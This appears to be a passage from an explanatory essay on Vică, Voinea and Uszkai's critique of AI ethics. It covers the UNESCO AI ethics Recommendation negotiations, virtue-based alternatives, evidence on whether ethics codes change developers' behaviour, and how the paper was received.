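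The disagreements also did not divide the states into two sides. Vică and colleagues describe a symbolic struggle between the West and countries such as Iran, China and Venezuela. Geingos mentions neither China nor Venezuela, but this proves little, because she mostly names states that asked her to note their views. Several of the states she does name belong to neither side. Singapore feared that a general requirement to share code could infringe intellectual property rights. Japan wanted to leave open whether an AI system might one day have legal personality, and Poland and Morocco jointly complained about a reference to constitutional practice.

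Paragraph 26 ends with the Recommendation's boldest sentence, that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The sentence is not in the first draft of September 2020. GPD, which commented on both the April draft and the final text, welcomed it in August 2021 as additional language, so it may have been added during the negotiation, though it could also have come from the written comments a few months earlier. Either way, governments reviewed the paragraph and kept the sentence. The requirement that a human make the final decision also became broader. It applied to life-and-death decisions in the first draft, and the adopted text adds decisions whose effects are hard to reverse.

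These clauses count against the claim that diplomacy eliminates bold content, but less against the paper's other claim, that states sign such texts to signal values they don't intend to act on. Paragraph 26 doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government can endorse the paragraph and deny that its own cameras qualify. IPS pointed out within days of the adoption that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance. The two claims are in tension, because a government that expects to ignore a clause has little reason to negotiate its removal.

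### Power

Vică and colleagues also say, wrongly, that the UNESCO document contains "no remarks about power". Paragraph 3(c) includes a warning that AI can concentrate cultural content, data, markets and income "in the hands of only a few actors". This warning was already in the first draft, before the April session. In the preamble, the states acknowledge "asymmetric access to knowledge and technologies" and the danger that AI will deepen inequalities between countries. Paragraph 28 gives the most technologically advanced countries a "responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced, although the experts had originally written "obligation".

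A narrower criticism would have been fair. Paragraph 3(c) names no company or country, and it treats concentration mainly as a threat to cultural diversity. Paragraph 4 addresses member states both as users of AI and as the authorities that regulate it, but does not mention the conflict between these roles. For example, a government whose police ministry buys surveillance software may also decide whether that software is lawful.

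### After the adoption

Russia, China and others were still raising amendments at UNESCO's General Conference in November 2021, according to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a briefing on the Recommendation by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The conference adopted the text on 23 November without substantive changes.

The Recommendation then produced something like the moral bureaucracy that Vică and colleagues had predicted. It commits UNESCO to developing a readiness assessment, which a government can use to examine whether its laws, institutions and infrastructure are ready for the Recommendation, and an ethical impact assessment for AI systems. Russia had argued in June that both should be available only "upon request" and that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Delegates had already restricted UNESCO's help to "interested Member States". GPD was concerned instead that the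 ethical assessment might distract governments from assessments based purely on human rights.

UNESCO published both tools in 2023, and dozens of governments have since begun or completed the readiness assessment. Participation is voluntary, and a poor result doesn't stop a government from using any AI system, so this moral bureaucracy has very little power.

The number of assessments also does not measure changes in law. Chile completed one in 2023, and its government sent an AI bill to Congress in May 2024. But the bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, so it is hard to tell what UNESCO contributed. The EU's ban on social scoring cannot be a result of the Recommendation, because the European Commission proposed a version of the ban seven months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. The EU may instead have influenced the Recommendation, since GPD noted that paragraph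 26 brought it into line with efforts in the EU.

*Do Ethics in AI Still Matter?* (2025), an essay on the Recommendation, calls it a valuable but somewhat incomplete framework that needs continued commitment from governments. The United States is about to withdraw that commitment by leaving UNESCO. It had also left at the end of 2018, so it could only observe the negotiation, and it rejoined in 2023. It announced the new departure in July 2025, and a Chinese news report, 环球网's *"美国将退出"！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), lists UNESCO among several bodies the country is leaving. Under UNESCO's constitution, the departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, will then no longer be one of the member states that the Recommendation asks to "engage" their companies.

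## What do the authors propose instead, and how was the paper received?

Vică and colleagues propose no programme to replace the codes and committees they criticise. They concede that rules based on human rights are necessary, though not sufficient. They also reject managing AI systems collectively, as people manage a shared pasture or Wikipedia, because AI systems are not common property (they think data perhaps should be). In half a sentence of the conclusion, they say that an ethical infrastructure wastes money unless it helps the people who work with AI to develop moral and intellectual virtues. The only other thing they offer is a warning to ethicists who take jobs with companies or governments.

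### Dirty hands

The warning draws on what the American philosopher Michael Walzer wrote in 1973 about the problem of dirty hands, in which a politician can do good only by doing something wrong. In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate can win an election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local boss. Walzer thinks the candidate may be right to make the deal but still does wrong and ought to feel guilty.

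Vică and colleagues give two examples. An ethicist at Google might have to accept some for-profit intrusions on privacy to get the company to do more about unfair bias in its data processing. A diplomat negotiating AI ethics for a Western democracy might have to give up some principles, because the government wants to be re-elected or because countries with a different moral outlook will accept a text only after "an unsettling balancing of human rights".

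The Google case fits Walzer better. Users lose some of their privacy in a bargain they were never asked about, so the ethicist has helped to wrong them. A diplomat who settles for a weaker text may have wronged nobody. When the UNESCO delegates dropped the right to know about algorithmic decisions, they made an ordinary compromise in a non-binding document. Their decision to leave sexual orientation and gender identity out of the lists of protected characteristics comes closer to dirty hands, because people who already face persecution lost a text they could have cited.

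Vică and colleagues don't say when such compromises become unacceptable, but part of an answer follows from their account of companies. Walzer's candidate gains the power to do good in office by making the deal, whereas they say in-house ethicists have little or no influence on design or business. An ethicist who tolerates the privacy intrusions with no real prospect of reducing bias therefore has dirty hands without achieving any good in return. Anyone considering such a job could start by asking whether the ethics office has ever refused to approve a project, a question Biddle and colleagues suggest putting to companies.

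### Practical wisdom

The half-sentence on virtue rests on a point about motivation. Vică and colleagues, following the Romanian philosopher Cristian Iftode, complain that modern ethics has become a kind of law-making and has lost sight of why anyone would act morally. They think no law or recommendation, however convincing, can supply the whole motive for acting morally.

They had worked out an alternative in *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI* (Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues, 2021), written under the same grant with Mihaela Constantinescu, also of the University of Bucharest. The paper starts from the Aristotelian view that people are morally responsible for an action if they know what they are doing and freely choose it. To act well, they must also do the right thing for the right reasons and in the right circumstances. Aristotle distinguishes virtues of character,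 such as courage, which people acquire by practice, from "dianoetic" or intellectual virtues. The most important intellectual virtue here is *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires. It takes experience, because nobody can apply general rules mechanically. For example, a developer may know several statistical definitions of fairness and still not see which one matters when a bank lends to people with short credit histories.

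Constantinescu and colleagues argue that a machine-learning system might have the intellectual virtues that need only study, but not practical wisdom, and that it has no desires from which virtues of character could grow. They conclude that responsibility stays with people, and suggest ethical counselling throughout a system's development, along with teaching based on thought experiments, scenarios and stories. The training should fit the technology and local practice, which would meet the objection that general guidelines treat all developers alike.

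The same paper is more favorable to rules than "The Emperor is Naked". Its four authors say that guidelines are important, although many are too rigid or too vague, and that both soft and hard regulation help. They recommend concrete technical standards with certification, such as those of the IEEE, which could later become part of the law.

The authors' attack on moral diplomacy is hard to reconcile with their view that developers' responsibility depends on the standards of their moral communities. They cite the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world judged whom a self-driving car should spare. Countries fell into three clusters with different preferences, for instance about how much priority to give the young. But if a community's standards determine what is responsible, a developer who builds a social-scoring system for a public that approves of it has acted responsibly.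 The authors would need a standard above the community's, and human rights are the obvious candidate.

Vică, Voinea and Uszkai admit that even perfectly virtuous developers could not guarantee that every decision by a learning system would be ethical. They respond with the economist Harold Demsetz's "nirvana fallacy", the mistake of judging a workable solution against an ideal one. This is a fair defence, but it also counts against their assessment of the UNESCO meeting, which they judged by Habermas's ideal conditions.

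Vică (2023) brought the two lines of thought together in *The choreography of virtues for living with AI*, a short essay of 13 October 2023 for SEFI, the European Society for Engineering Education. The "choreography" is a continuing partnership between human moral reflection and AI systems' ability to sort data and make predictions. Vică writes that AI's creators can see what is right without explicit rules if they cultivate their own character, and that they can sometimes see it even when it conflicts with the rules, when these are "the result of diplomatic negotiations, not of moral deliberation".

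This goes too far, because how a rule came about is a poor guide to whether anyone should follow it. The UNESCO sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance went through diplomatic negotiation, but an engineer who ignored it because they trusted their own virtue would be making a mistake. People are also bad judges of their own character, which is one reason for having rules.

Vică concedes in the essay that the focus on virtue has "neither solved nor dissolved the problem" and has only moved it to other questions, such as what an AI designer's working environment should be like. Vică adds that the economic race in AI does not favour such questions, and puts some hope in teaching ethics and political philosophy in every school and in robotics for children. Uszkai (2026) lists a co-written article on children's friendships with robots and the development of Aristotelian virtue, and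 two on AI systems that would advise people on moral questions.

### Can character solve a political problem?

Vică, Voinea and Uszkai describe the fight over AI ethics as a fight over power, which better character doesn't seem to address. A company that sells cameras to the police can replace an engineer who objects, leaving the people being filmed no better off. Constantinescu and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn that attention to developers alone can hide questionable business practices, and that it is "almost impossible" to develop virtues in an immoral environment. If so, the training works best in companies that already behave well and therefore need it least.

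In its diesel scandal, Volkswagen used software that detected when regulators were testing a car and cut its emissions until the test was over. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports that software engineers raised objections with management but did not go to the authorities. So at least some of them could see what was wrong, but they may have lacked courage or a safe way to report it. A government can do little about courage, but it can protect whistle-blowers by law, and UNESCO's negotiators kept such protection in the Recommendation.

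Vică and colleagues could give a more thoroughly Aristotelian answer by supporting both virtue and binding law, as the paper with Constantinescu already partly does. Aristotle thought that lawmakers make citizens good by forming their habits, and the authors recall that he saw ethics as part of politics. On this view, rules and penalties are part of moral education, since engineers get regular practice in noticing risks when their employer has to document them and answer to an inspector. Vică and colleagues would have to drop the suggestion that states are no better placed than companies to regulate AI.

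### Do codes change what people do?

Uszkai returned to company codes at a management conference in Bucharest in November 2022, with Toni Gibea of the Bucharest University of Economic Studies. In *The (Business) Ethics of AI Regulation*, Gibea and Uszkai (2022) say they turned to companies because they doubt that moral diplomacy can work. They describe an "ought-is problem", a reversal of David Hume's point that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is". They say that people who write codes seem to assume that stating what employees ought to do is enough to make them do it.

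Their best evidence is the experiment by McNamara and colleagues on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 short cases based mostly on dilemmas programmers had posted online. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' answers in any case, for students or professionals.

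The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than Gibea and Uszkai suggest when they call its results "pretty bleak". Both groups read that the company cared about ethics, so the researchers compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. They also measured only what people said they would do, and their sample was small enough that they could have missed a moderate effect. In one case on intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the same answer, against 50% of those who didn't. With 11 cases, a gap this large can easily arise by chance, and the students showed nothing similar, so it is not evidence that the code works. It does mean that the study cannot rule out a useful effect. McNamara and colleagues also mention several earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code.

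In their most suggestive result, 19 students recognised that one of the cases resembled the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them said they would build the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to build it. Knowledge of the story was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but the result gives some support to Constantinescu and colleagues' idea of teaching with stories.

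Gibea and Uszkai apply uneven standards to the rest of the evidence. They distrust a study by Kelley, who interviewed 49 employees of organisations with AI principles and concluded that the principles were effective, within limits. They argue that employees may hide their opinions from an interviewer, or exaggerate if they are angry and about to leave. Yet they rely on research by Ville Vakkuri and colleagues, who also used interviews, at five companies, and found that developers think ethics is important but ignore it in their work.

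For better evidence Gibea and Uszkai propose longitudinal studies. Researchers would measure an organisation's conduct on AI before it adopts a code, and again six months, a year or several years later. They foresee three obstacles:

- Moral behaviour is hard to measure under controlled conditions.
- Close monitoring could infringe the rights of the employees under study.
- Companies have little incentive to commit themselves for years and disclose everything relevant.

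The design also needs a comparison group. If a company adopts a code in the same year that a new law takes effect, and then improves, a before-and-after measurement cannot separate the code's effect from the law's. Research on smoking, which Gibea and Uszkai use as an analogy, follows both smokers and non-smokers. With a comparison group, the design could also test the claim about states, by checking whether governments that endorsed UNESCO's Recommendation later used less mass surveillance than they otherwise would have.

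The virtue-based alternative needs the same test, and the evidence that Gibea and Uszkai review is mixed. One meta-analysis found ethics teaching relatively effective when it was interactive, and another study found that seminars on animal ethics led students to eat less meat at the university cafeteria. Other studies found no change in students' attitudes or awareness. Research also found that professional ethicists behave no better than other people, which casts doubt on the hope of improving AI by teaching ethics to engineers.

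### Reception

"The Emperor is Naked" has attracted little attention. PhilArchive, an open philosophy archive, has listed the article since November 2021 and shows 754 downloads. Most citations seem to come from its own authors. Constantinescu and colleagues mention it once, in a list of criticisms of AI ethics. Gibea and Uszkai use it more and repeat two of its slips, the 79% figure for tech workers and the claim that Metzinger coined "ethics washing".

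The independent exception is an article by Biddle and colleagues, which cites the paper in defining ethics washing, the term Vică, Voinea and Uszkai wanted to replace. There is no known sustained reply to the concept of moral diplomacy or to the UNESCO case study.

Other critics have reached related conclusions. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) calls AI principles meaningless, toothless, and isolated from an industry and an education system that largely ignore ethics. Munn also thinks they are dangerous, because they take money and expertise away from better work. Vică and colleagues make a similar complaint about wasted resources. Both claims are equally hard to verify, since the people who draft principles might not otherwise have audited algorithms. Munn's alternatives are more concrete than those of Vică and colleagues. Munn wants companies to consult the groups that AI harms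 most and developers to document their datasets and audit their systems, backed by fines, lawsuits or bans. Munn thus relies on governments for enforcement, whereas Vică and colleagues doubt governments' motives.

van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, blames the focus on principles itself for making ethics easy to abuse. Van Maanen draws on casuistry, the practice of reasoning from particular cases, and on Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin's experience on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. The commissioners could usually agree on what to do in a specific case, and began to differ only when they turned to general principles. UNESCO's delegates spent nearly a day on the word "trade-off", and might have got further by starting with facial recognition in a railway station. Like Constantinescu and colleagues,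 van Maanen appeals to practical wisdom, but uses it to understand a political situation and not primarily to improve the engineer. This fits the diagnosis in "The Emperor is Naked" better than its authors' own remedy does.

*Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, a more recent critique that Parviainen wrote for a conference in Tampere in November 2024, cites van Maanen but not Vică and colleagues. Parviainen uses Thao Phan and colleagues' term "virtue economy" to describe how technology companies buy moral credibility from university ethics labs. In 2023, for example, a company could pay $75,000 to sponsor a leading conference on fairness in computing, in return for a spoken acknowledgement and a display of its logo. Parviainen grants that such money can pay for independent criticism of the industry, though many researchers doubt that it leaves them fully independent. Vică and colleagues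 warn ethicists who want influence outside academia about dirty hands. On Parviainen's account, ethicists who stay at a university can face a version of the same problem, because industry money helps fund their departments.
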